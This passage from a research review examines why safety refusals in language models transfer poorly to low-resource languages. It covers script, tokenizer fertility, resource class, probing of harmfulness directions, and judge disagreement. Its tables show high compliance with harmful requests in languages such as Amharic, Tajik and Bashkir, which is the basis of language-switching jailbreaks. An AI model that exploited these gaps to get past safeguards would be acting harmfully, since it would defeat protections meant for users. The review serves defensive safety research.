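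Transfer also worked well between some unrelated languages. Arabic was a better source for Indonesian than Malay was, perhaps because the Malay dataset had fewer than half as many hateful posts. Korean and Chinese, another good pair, belong to different families and differ in word order. After reading examples, Bokaei and colleagues suggest that such pairs share religious and political themes or similar kinds of insult, but they present this as a hypothesis because they had no measure of cultural similarity. Explicit slurs and death threats transferred even between distant languages, while sarcasm and historical allusions often did not.

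Studies of unlearning (training a model to forget particular material) also find that relatedness between languages has some effect. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) tested this in ten languages with Aya Expanse 8B. Of the language distances it compared, syntactic distance correlated most strongly with transfer, with an absolute correlation of 0.35 to 0.40 depending on the method, which accounts for at most 16% of the variation. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports that forgetting spreads more readily between languages with the same script or family, and that differences in pretraining coverage make it spread more in one direction than the other.

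### Why hate speech and refusals may differ

A hate-speech classifier has to learn from its training posts what counts as hateful in a given dataset. Much of that is local, such as which groups people insult and what they call them. Urdu posts contain many of the same targets and insults as Hindi ones, so a model can learn things from them that it wouldn't learn from English posts. The RefusEU models had less to learn, because they had probably kept most of their ability to recognise a harmful request. Restoring the link between recognising harm and refusing in any one language could therefore restore it in the others too.

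The form of the output also affects the results. A chat model can refuse a Slovak request in English and still count as safe, which favours English as a source language whatever the target. A classifier outputs one of two labels, so it gains nothing from switching to English.

Differences between the datasets probably exaggerate the effect of language relatedness in the hate-speech results. The hate-speech datasets came from different teams, platforms and years, and neighbouring languages may have more similar datasets as well as more similar grammar. RefusEU, by contrast, used the same 14 categories of harm and the same method of writing requests in every language.

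The choice of languages in RefusEU makes an effect of relatedness on refusals harder to detect. All 12 languages are Indo-European and use the Latin alphabet, so even the least related pairs are fairly close by worldwide standards. The hate-speech matrix covers a wider range, which makes a correlation with similarity easier to detect. It includes Urdu and Hindi, which are much closer to each other than either is to Korean. The small effect of relatedness in RefusEU therefore does not rule out a larger one between, for example, English and Korean.

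## Tests that isolate script and tokenization

All 12 languages in RefusEU use the Latin alphabet, so training on it cannot show whether a difference in script weakens safety transfer. Researchers have tested the effect of script by rewriting the same language in a different script and by comparing languages with similar resources but different scripts.

Serbian is well suited to testing the effect of script because software can convert its Cyrillic spelling into Latin letter by letter. *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026), a study of how models represent concepts, did this with Serbian translations of 90 English sentences. The two versions of each sentence have the same grammar, meaning and translation errors, so only the spelling can explain a difference in how a model handles them. Persian and Tajik are a similar pair, since they are closely related but usually written in different scripts.

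Changing the script, however, also changes the tokens, the subword overlap with English and how familiar the text is to the model, so any of these could explain an effect. Most of the Hindi in a typical pretraining corpus is in Devanagari, its usual script. A model may therefore do worse on Hindi in Latin letters even if sharing a script with English helps. To rule out familiarity, researchers have to change the script before pretraining.

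### Pretraining on romanized text

Zhang, Jencks and colleagues (2026), in *One Form to Transfer Them All*, tested how written form affects performance on ordinary language tasks, not safety. They pretrained models on the same text in three forms: native spelling, romanized text (rewritten in Latin letters) and the International Phonetic Alphabet (IPA), which records pronunciation. The text covered four language pairs: English and Spanish, Russian and Polish, Hindi and Urdu, and Tamil and Malayalam. The last three pairs are related languages in different scripts. Each form had its own vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, and the largest models had about 1 billion parameters.

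They measured subword overlap with a version of the Jaccard index that takes account of how often each token occurs:

$$J_w = \frac{\sum_t \min(c_1(t),\, c_2(t))}{\sum_t \max(c_1(t),\, c_2(t))}$$

Here $c_1(t)$ and $c_2(t)$ are the counts of token $t$ in equally large samples of the two languages. A token that occurs 30 times in one sample and 10 times in the other adds 10 to the numerator and 30 to the denominator.

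| Pair | Native spelling | IPA | Romanized |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Spanish | 0.149 | 0.059 | 0.154 |
| Russian–Polish | 0.066 | 0.104 | 0.200 |
| Hindi–Urdu | 0.007 | 0.243 | 0.066 |
| Tamil–Malayalam | 0.004 | 0.127 | 0.195 |

Romanization gave the Russian–Polish and Tamil–Malayalam pairs more overlap than English and Spanish have. It helped the Hindi–Urdu pair less, probably because Urdu spelling usually omits short vowels and letter-by-letter conversion does not restore them.

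To test transfer, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the models on four languages that were not in the pretraining data. One task was to identify what a user wants from a voice assistant. These are the F1 scores of the largest models, out of 100:

| Unseen language | Native spelling | IPA | Romanized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 57.5 | 61.9 | 64.7 |
| Bengali | 59.2 | 68.4 | 70.1 |
| Greek | 61.5 | 71.0 | 71.3 |
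| French | 67.5 | 68.9 | 75.6 |

Romanized pretraining worked best for all four languages, but removing a script barrier was not the only reason. French already uses the Latin alphabet and loses little more than its accents when romanized, yet it gained 8.1 points, more than Arabic did (7.2). One possible reason is that all eight pretraining languages now used Latin letters, so more of the vocabulary and the training went to tokens that French also uses.

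The gains also did not follow subword overlap. IPA cut the overlap between English and Spanish by more than half, but the largest model's Spanish score on the same task rose from 82.2 to 84.0. Hindi and Urdu had almost four times as much overlap in IPA as in romanized text, yet the romanized model scored slightly higher in both languages.

Zhang and colleagues report that the advantage of romanization grows with model size, but it did so on only some tests. From the smallest model to the largest, the average gain in the unseen languages fell from 14.4 to 9.0 points on the voice-assistant task but rose from 1.6 to 6.3 points on a task that involved judging whether one sentence follows from another. It is therefore hard to predict from these results how much romanized pretraining would help a chat model hundreds of times larger.

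### Changing the script after pretraining

Tests of released chat models can change the script only after pretraining, which can give very different results. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned and tested their largest native-spelling model on romanized text, its average voice-assistant score in the eight pretraining languages fell from 82.9 to 64.0, and its Hindi score fell from 84.7 to 57.1. GPT-2 Large, an older model pretrained on English, had learned little about the native spellings, so it had little to lose from the switch. The same treatment raised its average score from 45.0 to 60.9.

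The tokenizer also affects the result. Tufa, Markov and Vossen (2024), in *Unknown Script*, fine-tuned older models to tag parts of speech in Amharic, a language absent from the models' pretraining data. Amharic uses the Ge'ez script, which shares no characters with the Latin or Arabic alphabets. Multilingual BERT's F1 score was 0.23 in Ge'ez and 0.84 in romanized Amharic. RoBERTa, an English model, scored 0.82 in Ge'ez and 0.86 in romanized Amharic. Its tokenizer works on bytes, the units in which computers store all text, so it can represent any script. Many current chat models resemble RoBERTa in that they can fall back on bytes. Typology made little difference in this test. A model pretrained on Arabic, a relative of Amharic, scored 0.81 on the romanized text, while a comparable English model scored 0.82.

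Newer models can usually read both native script and Latin letters, but often do better with native script. *VakyArth* (2026) tested how well models understand implied meaning in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. Average accuracy was 76.5% in native script and 70.6% in Latin letters. In Malayalam, Qwen3-32B did 23 points better in native script, while Cohere's Command A did slightly worse. The effect of script evidently depends on the model as well as the language.

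The evidence is mostly against a shared alphabet being the main route for safety transfer, since romanization should then make models safer. *BanglaShield* (2026) had six models classify requests in Bangla (Bengali) by how harmful they were. The models labelled 47.0% of the unsafe requests as safe in Bangla script and 63.4% in Latin letters, although one of the six, Gemma 4, showed no significant change. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) also found different failure rates in native and converted script, but which script had the higher rate depended on the language.

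*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) examined how often models call a tool in response to a harmful request. Romanizing Hindi and Chinese did not close the safety gap. Across seven languages, bytes per character did not predict the failure rate (r = −0.16). Igbo, which uses the Latin alphabet and needs only 1.14 bytes per character, had one of the largest gaps. But bytes per character is a poor substitute for fertility, because a tokenizer can still split Igbo words into many short pieces.

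In *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026), models detected hate speech more consistently in romanized Urdu than in Urdu's usual script. But the two sets of posts came from different datasets, so content rather than script could explain the difference.

Sharing a script with English could still help, since the harm from unfamiliar spelling may have outweighed the benefit. A cleaner test would give the same refusal training to two models pretrained on the same text, one on the version in native script and the other on a romanized version.

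### African languages with similar resources

Comparing languages in their usual scripts avoids the problem of unfamiliar spelling. In *TukaBench*, Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on harmful requests in English and seven African languages, of which only Amharic does not use the Latin alphabet. They sorted the answers into refusals, harmful answers and deflections. A deflection neither refuses nor helps, usually because the model has misunderstood the request.

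In six of the languages, three native speakers labelled the answers of five models to the same 50 requests. The table counts both harmful answers and deflections as failures:

| Language | Resources, as ranked in the study | Refused | Harmful answer | Deflected | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | Highest | 61.6% | 29.2% | 9.2% | 38.4% |
| Hausa | Second | 42.8% | 47.6% | 9.6% | 57.2% |
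| Chichewa | Lowest group | 36.4% | 41.6% | 22.0% | 63.6% |
| Igbo | Lowest group | 26.8% | 22.0% | 51.2% | 73.2% |
| Yoruba | Lowest group | 26.8% | 34.4% | 38.8% | 73.2% |
| Amharic | Similar to Hausa | 15.2% | 21.6% | 63.2% | 84.8% |

Among the five Latin-script languages, failures were less common in those with more resources. This pattern holds only if deflections count as failures, because harmful answers alone were most common in Hausa and least common in Igbo.

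The models deflected more than six times as often in Amharic as in Hausa, although the two languages have similar resources. Akinode and colleagues suggest that script is the main reason, since tokenizers split Amharic's Ge'ez script into many pieces, which may make the requests harder to understand.

One non-Latin language is not enough to test that explanation. Amharic is also the only Semitic language of the seven and the only one that normally puts the verb last, so typology could explain the same result. Anything unusual about the Amharic requests would also look like an effect of script. Deflection rates can also differ greatly between languages that share a script, as they did between Igbo (51%) and Chichewa (22%), which both use the Latin alphabet and belong to the same resource group.

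The gap between Amharic and Hausa also depends on the type of request. Akinode and colleagues published results for three sets, from which one can calculate average deflection rates over nine models:

| Harmful requests | English | Hausa | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated from an existing English set | 1.8% | 8.6% | 7.2% |
| The same set adapted to African settings | 7.0% | 17.9% | 22.1% |
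| Written for African settings | 7.7% | 17.1% | 37.5% |

The models did not deflect more often in Amharic on the translated set, as they should have if they had trouble reading Ge'ez in general. The other two sets mention more local people, places and institutions, and the models may not recognise these names in Ge'ez spelling. Labelling errors by GPT-4.1 may also contribute. In the check against native speakers, it agreed with them on 57% of answers in Amharic and 70% in Hausa.

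*IndicSafe* (2026) compared South Asian languages. Several models gave safe responses less often in Odia, Gujarati and Kannada than in Hindi, Urdu and Tamil, which have more resources. Language family is unlikely to explain the difference, because each group contains two Indo-Aryan languages and one Dravidian language. A division between Latin and non-Latin scripts cannot explain it, because none of the languages compared normally uses the Latin alphabet. Fertility could still explain it, since it tends to be higher for languages with less text.

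### Fertility and comprehension in 16 languages

da Silva and Eicher (2026), in *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, tested fertility and script together, although for reading comprehension and not for safety. Five recent models read professionally translated articles in different languages and answered questions about them. The questions and answers were always in English, so the scores did not depend on how well a model writes in the other language. The comprehension gap is a model's score with the English article minus its score with the translation.

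They then correlated the average gap in each of 16 languages with three properties of the language. Resource class follows Joshi and colleagues' scheme, in which a higher number means more resources.

| Property | Correlation with the gap | After controlling for resource class |
|---|---|---|
| Resource class | −0.594 | – |
| Fertility | 0.455 | 0.100 |
| Non-Latin script | 0.000 | 0.122 |

Only the correlation with resource class was significant (p = 0.015). The last column contains partial correlations. For fertility $F$, the gap $G$ and resource class $C$, the formula is

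$$r_{FG \cdot C} = \frac{r_{FG} - r_{FC}\,r_{GC}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{FC}^2)(1 - r_{GC}^2)}}$$

The published values imply a correlation of about −0.67 between fertility and resource class. Languages with fewer resources tended to have higher fertility, which accounts for most of the link between fertility and the gap. If the same formula is used to control for fertility instead, resource class has a correlation of about −0.44 with the gap. That is stronger than the 0.100 for fertility but short of the 0.51 needed for significance with 16 languages and one control. Resource class is therefore the better predictor, but the study could not establish a separate effect of either one.

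The measurements may also understate the role of fertility. Da Silva and Eicher calculated it with a single OpenAI tokenizer, although the five models came from five companies. A model with a more multilingual vocabulary would split the same text into fewer tokens. The result for script rests on only three languages with non-Latin scripts (Amharic, Georgian and Nepali).

### Is fertility a cause or a by-product?

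Other studies have found a more consistent link between fertility (tokens per word) and performance. Lundin and colleagues compared fertility with accuracy on exam questions in 16 African languages, using ten models and five subjects. Accuracy fell as fertility rose in all 50 combinations of model and subject, and the relationship was significant in 12 of them after correction for multiple tests. In these 12, each additional token per word was associated with a drop in accuracy of 8 to 18.5 percentage points.

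Such a link has two possible explanations. A language that is rare in a tokenizer's training text ends up with high fertility. The extra tokens may make the language harder for the model to process, so that a low data share does harm partly through fertility. Or the model may do badly simply because it was trained on little text in the language, and high fertility is a by-product of the same shortage.

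The partial correlations fit the by-product explanation slightly better. If a low data share caused harm mainly through fertility, controlling for fertility should remove most of the correlation with resource class. Most of that correlation remained, but controlling for resource class removed most of the correlation with fertility.

Lundin and colleagues' results also show that high fertility does not determine how well a model performs. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 use the same tokenizer, but R1 has extra training in reasoning. In the African languages, V3 answered 54.0% of the questions correctly and R1 answered 67.1%, while their English scores were almost the same (88.4% and 90.0%).

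Experiments that change the tokens but not the text are more informative. When von Rad and colleagues built vocabularies from fewer languages, transfer hardly changed. In the romanized pretraining experiment by Zhang and colleagues, Hindi, Tamil and Malayalam needed about three times as many tokens in native script as in Latin letters. If fertility had been holding them back, they should have gained most from romanization. These are the average gains for the largest model:

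| Task | Hindi, Tamil and Malayalam | The other pretraining languages |
|---|---|---|
| Voice-assistant requests | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Summarising articles (no Malayalam or Polish) | 5.6 | 2.3 |

They gained clearly more only in summarisation, the one task that required the model to write in the language. That result is uncertain because the scoring compared romanized summaries with romanized references and native summaries with native ones. For tasks that mainly require understanding, such as detecting a harmful request, the experiment gives little evidence that high fertility was the main obstacle. But none of these experiments tested refusals, and fertility might still weaken a model's internal signal of harm.

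## What models' internal states show about harmful requests in other languages

When a model answers a harmful request in Amharic that it would refuse in English, it may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected the harm and still not refused. Scarce text, high fertility or an unfamiliar script could cause either failure, and the two can't be distinguished from the model's answer alone. To tell them apart, researchers examine the model's internal representations while it processes the request.

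### Probes, harmfulness directions and AUROC

A probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's internal representation of a request to predict a property of that request, such as whether it is harmful. Researchers usually take the representation of the last token at one layer, because the model has processed the whole request by that token. A probe can show that the representation contains the information, but not that the model uses it.

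The simplest probe is a harmfulness direction. A researcher averages the representations of many harmful requests ($\mu_H$) and of many harmless ones ($\mu_N$), subtracts one average from the other and scales the result to length 1:

$$v = \frac{\mu_H - \mu_N}{\|\mu_H - \mu_N\|}, \qquad s(x) = h(x) \cdot v$$

Here $h(x)$ is the representation of request $x$, and $s(x)$ is its harmfulness score. Harmful requests should have higher scores than harmless ones.

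AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores separate the two groups. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. In the invented example below, the model refuses any request that scores above 6:

| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | AUROC | Harmful requests refused |
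|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9, 8, 7 | 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 3 of 3 |
| Language B | 5, 4, 3 | −1, −2, −3 | 1 | 0 of 3 |
| Language C | 5, 3, 1 | 4, 2, 0 | 0.67 | 0 of 3 |

The model refuses nothing in B or C, but for different reasons. In B the scores still separate the groups perfectly but are 4 points lower, so a lower threshold would restore the refusals. In C the groups overlap, so no threshold would work well.

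### Evidence that the information is present

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied 14 languages and concluded that a model has the same refusal direction in every language where it refuses reliably. The paper attributed failures outside English mainly to overlap between the models' internal states for harmful and harmless requests, as in language C.

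The silhouette score, their own measure of overlap, fits the failures poorly. It compares how close each request is to its own group and to the other group, and higher values mean cleaner separation. In Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 0.50 for English, 0.22 for German and 0.32 for Yoruba, yet the model complied with 3.5% of harmful requests in German and 82.9% in Yoruba.

Aziz and colleagues argue that many low-resource languages are more like language B. They computed a single harmfulness direction from pooled data in ten high-resource languages, then used it to score 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each of 23 languages. The refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 87.9% in the high-resource tier to 43.9% in the low-resource tier. The direction still separated harmful from harmless requests, with an AUROC above 0.85 in most languages and well above chance in all of them.

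In all three models, harmful requests scored lower on average in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, so fewer reached the range in which the model usually refuses. Qwen2.5-7B refused only 4.4% of the harmful requests in Amharic, but a classifier applied to its internal states labelled 83.6% of those requests as harmful after calibration with 32 harmful and 32 harmless Amharic examples.

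Aziz and colleagues also tested whether calibration examples from one low-resource language helped in another. In Gemma-2-9B, they helped almost as much as examples from the language itself (average F1 of 0.908 versus 0.912), but in Llama 3.1 8B they were much less useful (0.628 versus 0.804). Neither language family nor script predicted which pairs worked well across the three models, though six low-resource languages are too few to rule out an effect of either.

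### Chinese, Japanese and the choice of judge

The refusal rates for individual languages help separate the effect of typological distance from that of pretraining data share. Chinese and Japanese have plenty of text but are unrelated to English and use other scripts, while Sinhala is Indo-European, like English, but has little text.

| Harmful requests refused | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
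|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.5% | 97.9% | 92.7% |
| German | 87.2% | 95.5% | 81.3% |
| Chinese | 81.3% | 92.1% | 82.0% |
| Japanese | 80.8% | 89.7% | 57.0% |
| Sinhala | 41.4% | 67.0% | 40.9% |

All three models refused far more often in Chinese and Japanese than in Sinhala, which fits the data-share explanation. Among the ten high-resource languages, however, Japanese had the lowest refusal rate in every model, and Chinese had the second lowest in Qwen and Gemma. Qwen's developer is Chinese, so a shortage of Chinese text is unlikely to explain its lower rate in Chinese. Typological distance or script may therefore lower refusal rates by a few points even when training text is plentiful.

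Llama's rate of 57.0% in Japanese looks like much stronger evidence for distance, but it depends on the judge. Aziz and colleagues used GPT-4o mini and then repeated the scoring with two guard models, Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard. Wang and colleagues had tested the same model on PolyRefuse, the same benchmark, by translating the responses into English and scoring them with a third guard model, WildGuard. These are Llama's refusal rates under each judge:

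| Language | GPT-4o mini | Qwen3Guard | WildGuard | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92.7% | 93.0% | 98.1% | 97.2% |
| German | 81.3% | 88.1% | 96.5% | 96.9% |
| Chinese | 82.0% | 83.0% | 88.1% | 96.3% |
| Japanese | 57.0% | 65.0% | 75.0% | 95.3% |
| Korean | 50.5% | 57.5% | 70.8% | 95.6% |

The gap between English and Japanese is 36 points with GPT-4o mini as the judge and 2 points with PolyGuard. Aziz and colleagues checked GPT-4o mini's verdicts by hand only in the six low-resource languages, so it is unclear which judge is right about Japanese.

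The drop in the low-resource tier is better supported. Scoring with Qwen3Guard changed the average refusal rate for harmful requests by less than 4 points in each model, across the four low-resource languages it could score. In the manual check, GPT-4o mini disagreed with the human labels on 45 of 600 responses, and in 32 of those it counted a refusal where the human did not. The true refusal rates in low-resource languages may therefore be slightly lower than reported.

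### Harmless requests that look harmful

A high AUROC is weak evidence that a probe detects harmfulness if the harmful and harmless requests also differ in other ways. Most of the harmful requests in PolyRefuse come from AdvBench, a collection of blatant requests for help with crimes and abuse, while the harmless ones come from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. A probe could separate them by topic or phrasing alone.

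Balani and Panda tested this with two sets of requests, an easy one from AdvBench and Alpaca and a hard one from XSTest, which has 250 safe requests worded like dangerous ones and 200 unsafe counterparts. (Their paper describes the 200 as safe too, apparently by mistake.) A classifier given only the length of each request had an AUROC of 0.688 on the easy set and 0.534 on the hard one, so length helped separate harmful requests from safe ones only in the easy set.

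They trained logistic probes on English requests alone and applied them to machine translations in nine languages. A logistic probe learns weights $w$ and a constant $b$ from labelled examples:

$$P(\text{harmful}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h(x) + b)}}$$

The loss is the AUROC on the easy test minus the AUROC on the hard one. The last column is chrF, a measure of translation quality. It compares the character sequences of the original English with those of a version translated into the language and back. A score of 100 means the two sets of sequences are identical.

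| Language | Tier | Easy, Qwen2.5-7B | Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | Loss, Qwen2.5-7B | Loss, Aya Expanse 8B | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Source | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 100.0 |
| French | High | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.007 | −0.005 | 72.8 |
| Spanish | High | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 76.6 |
| Mandarin | High | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.035 | 0.023 | 62.4 |
| Vietnamese | Medium | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.019 | 0.010 | 67.6 |
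| Arabic | Medium | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.039 | 0.029 | 67.7 |
| Hindi | Medium | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.069 | 0.019 | 72.0 |
| Swahili | Low | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.204 | 0.216 | 61.9 |
| Telugu | Low | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.208 | 0.173 | 68.6 |
| Amharic | Low | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.416 | 0.365 | 55.5 |

On the easy test, the probe worked almost as well in Swahili as in English, much as Aziz and colleagues had found. On the hard test, Qwen's average loss was 0.017 in the high tier, 0.042 in the medium tier and 0.276 in the low tier. In Amharic the probe did little better than guessing, with a 95% interval of 0.496 to 0.601.

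Balani and Panda conclude that the information about harm itself weakens in low-resource languages, and that the earlier result depended on easy comparisons. A probe that responds to words associated with crime would do well on the easy test in any language where the model has learned those words. It would fail on XSTest, where a harmless question about killing a frozen program contains the same verb as a question about killing a person. To distinguish these questions, the model has to represent how the words combine.

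Script does not predict the losses well. Swahili uses the Latin alphabet and Telugu has its own script, but their losses in Qwen were almost equal. Hindi is distantly related to English and Vietnamese is unrelated, yet Hindi had the larger loss in both models. Mandarin lost more than French or Spanish but far less than any low-resource language, which again suggests that distance has a small effect and resources a large one. The test included no low-resource Indo-European language, so the results cannot fully separate resources from ancestry.

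### Translation quality and fertility

Bad translations could also cause the losses, since a request should not look harmful to the model if translation removes its harmful meaning. Across the nine languages, worse translation went with larger losses in Qwen (r = −0.751, p = 0.020), but much of this correlation came from Amharic. Without Amharic, it weakened to r = −0.459 and was no longer significant.

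Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese offer a better comparison because their chrF scores are within about one point of each other. Telugu's loss in Qwen was about 5 times Arabic's and 11 times Vietnamese's. Swahili and Mandarin also have similar scores, at 61.9 and 62.4, but Swahili's loss was almost six times Mandarin's. Translation quality as measured by chrF therefore can't explain most of the difference between tiers. However, chrF is an imperfect measure here because the same program translated in both directions, and it may have recovered the original English even from Telugu that a native speaker would find odd.

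Fertility is harder to rule out, since languages with higher fertility tended to have larger losses in both models. The main exception is Hindi in Qwen. Qwen's tokenizer splits Hindi about as finely as Amharic (5.34 and 5.16 tokens per English word), but Hindi's loss was only a sixth of Amharic's. Hindi is not an exception in Aya, whose tokenizer uses 3.93 tokens for Hindi and 8.06 for Amharic.

Balani and Panda used partial correlations to compare tier and fertility with other factors held constant. As in the example given earlier, their p-values appear to ignore those controls. The table gives them alongside values that count the controls:

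| Correlation with the loss | Controls | Model | r | Published p | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier | chrF | Qwen | 0.695 | 0.038 | 0.056 |
| Tier | chrF | Aya | 0.709 | 0.032 | 0.049 |
| Tier | chrF and fertility | Qwen | 0.280 | 0.465 | 0.54 |
| Tier | chrF and fertility | Aya | 0.419 | 0.261 | 0.35 |
| Fertility | chrF and tier | Qwen | 0.558 | 0.118 | 0.19 |
| Fertility | chrF and tier | Aya | 0.547 | 0.128 | 0.20 |

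With translation quality held constant, the effect of tier is borderline significant in both models. The two results do not independently confirm each other, because both models received the same translations in the same nine languages.

Once fertility is also held constant, the correlation with tier falls by about half and is then lower than the correlation with fertility, although neither is significant. In da Silva and Eicher's reading-comprehension study, by contrast, resource class was the better predictor. Fertility may matter more for the signal of harm at the last token than for comprehension in general, but nine languages are too few to establish this.

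### Missing, unused or encoded differently

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, partly because AUROC is insensitive to gradual weakening when it is close to 1. If the scores in both groups follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, and the group averages are $g$ apart, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{g}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. On the easy test, Mandarin's AUROC of 0.999 corresponds to a gap of 4.4 standard deviations, and Amharic's 0.977 corresponds to 2.8. The AUROCs look almost the same, but the gap in Amharic is about a third smaller. An AUROC of 0.85, the level that most languages exceeded in the 23-language study, needs a gap of only 1.5 standard deviations. So the signal can be substantially weaker in a low-resource language and still pass as present.

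The hard test may also overstate how much information is missing. Balani and Panda changed the harmful requests as well as the harmless ones, and XSTest's unsafe questions may be harder to recognise than AdvBench's demands. For each test, they also used the layer that worked best in English, which may not be the best layer for Amharic. Most importantly, they trained their probe only on English, so it would miss information about harm that a model represents differently in Amharic.

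Ifebi and colleagues avoided this last problem by training a separate probe in each of 18 languages. They matched each harmful request with a harmless rewrite of the same structure and length, so the probes could gain little from those two cues. In Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya Expanse 8B, the probes' AUROC was at least 0.85 in the first three of the study's four resource tiers, which include Hindi and Swahili. In Yoruba and Zulu, it fell close to chance in the late layers.

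The harmfulness directions that the probes learned for other languages were 40 to 65 degrees from the English ones in the highest tier and 85 to 90 degrees in the lowest. Directions 90 degrees apart have nothing in common. A model can therefore hold information about harm in a form that its English refusal training does not act on.

The harmful and harmless versions of a request differ in a few words, so a probe trained in Swahili could score well by learning which Swahili words mark the harmful version. Its score is evidence that the model's states contain information about those words, but doesn't show that the model understands the request as harmful.

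Current evidence suggests that models probably have some information about whether a request is harmful in most low-resource languages, though this is least certain for Yoruba and Zulu. They usually have enough to tell a blatantly harmful request from an everyday instruction, but in many cases they do not act on it. They have much less of the information needed to tell a dangerous question from a harmless one that resembles it. If a developer only lowered the threshold for refusal in such a language, the model might refuse more harmful requests but also many harmless ones that share their vocabulary.

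### Four African languages

A study from August 2026 takes the opposite view to Aziz and colleagues. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, measured how much of the English refusal signal remains in Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi. They subtracted the average representation of harmless requests from that of harmful ones, in English ($r_{\text{en}}$) and in each target language ($r_{\text{target}}$), and calculated

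$$\text{retained signal} = 100 \times \frac{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\text{target}}}{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\text{en}}}$$

The result is 100% if the two differences are identical and 0% if they are at right angles. It is negative if they point in partly opposite directions. These are the values for literal translations:

| Language | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
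| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |
| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |

Eleven of the 12 values are below 10%. Oppong and colleagues conclude that models have no language-independent representation of harm, at least for these languages.

The main weakness of this comparison is that the harmless requests came from different sources in different languages. The English ones came from a dataset of safety prompts, the Twi ones from a collection of parallel English and Twi sentences, and the others from instruction data in each language. The harmful requests came from another source. In Twi, the difference between the harmful and harmless averages therefore includes the difference between a question to a chatbot and an ordinary sentence. Two languages could have low similarity on this measure because their harmless sets differ, even if the model represents harm identically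 in both.

Aziz and colleagues tested the same Llama and Qwen models, translated the same harmless requests into every language, and found a usable signal in Amharic and Swahili. The different datasets could account for much of the disagreement. A low retained signal is also compatible with good separation, because AUROC can remain high if the gap between harmful and harmless requests shrinks to a tenth of its English size but the scores within each group also become less spread out.

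The retained-signal figures come from a single layer. Oppong and colleagues also applied an English-trained probe across the middle and late layers, and its results depended heavily on the layer. English was the only well-resourced language they included, so it is hard to know whether 10% is unusually low without a figure for French or Chinese. They describe the evidence as correlational.

Native speakers also rewrote the harmful requests to suit local settings. The directions for the literal and localised versions were almost identical, with cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.996. Part of this similarity arises because both calculations subtract the same average for harmless requests.

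The pattern across languages does not clearly favour any of the four explanations. Hausa, Swahili and Twi all use the Latin alphabet, but sharing a script did not preserve the signal. If data share explained the pattern, Swahili would have the best result, but it does only in Llama. Twi had a small positive value in all three models, possibly because its harmless set is unusual.

### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

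The choice of languages is more informative in Ivanova's study of Qwen2.5-14B. Belarusian is closely related to Russian and uses the same alphabet. Tajik is so close to Persian that speakers largely understand each other, but it is written in Cyrillic, while Persian uses the Arabic script. Bashkir is a Turkic language, also in Cyrillic, with many Russian loanwords. The table adds English and Yoruba for comparison:

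| Language | Family | Script | Joshi class | Complied with harmful requests | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Indo-European (Germanic) | Latin | 5 | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | Indo-European (Slavic) | Cyrillic | 3 | 24.7% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | Niger-Congo | Latin | 2 | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | Turkic | Cyrillic | 1 | 87.9% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | Indo-European (Iranian) | Cyrillic | 1 | 92.0% | 0.065 |

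Distance from English does not explain these rates. The model complied more often in Tajik, which is Indo-European like English, than in Yoruba or Bashkir, which are unrelated to English. Script alone does not explain the rates either, as the contrast between Belarusian and Tajik already suggested.

A language may instead benefit from a well-resourced relative if the two share a script. A model can then apply what it learned from Russian to Belarusian, because the two languages share many word pieces. Persian helps less with Tajik, because the tokenizer splits the same word into entirely different pieces in the two scripts. In the 23-language study, the smaller Qwen2.5-7B refused 86.4% of harmful requests in Russian and 67.0% in Persian. Compliance in Belarusian is fairly close to what the Russian figure suggests, while compliance in Tajik is much higher than in Persian. The models and judges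 differ, so the comparison is rough.

Bashkir shares an alphabet and some borrowed words with Russian, but not its grammar or most of its basic vocabulary, and the model complied with 87.9% of harmful requests in Bashkir. This suggests that a shared alphabet and borrowed words are not enough for safety behaviour to carry over. On this reading, typology and subword overlap both matter, but the relevant distance is to the nearest language with plenty of pretraining text, which need not be English.

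Resource class explains the same results more simply, because compliance rises at every step down from class 5 to class 1. Belarusian has both a well-resourced relative in the same script and more resources of its own than the other three, so the results do not show which of these protects it. Tajik and Bashkir have neither advantage. The number of speakers does not help explain the pattern, since Tajik has more native speakers (8.4 million) than Belarusian (5.1 million).

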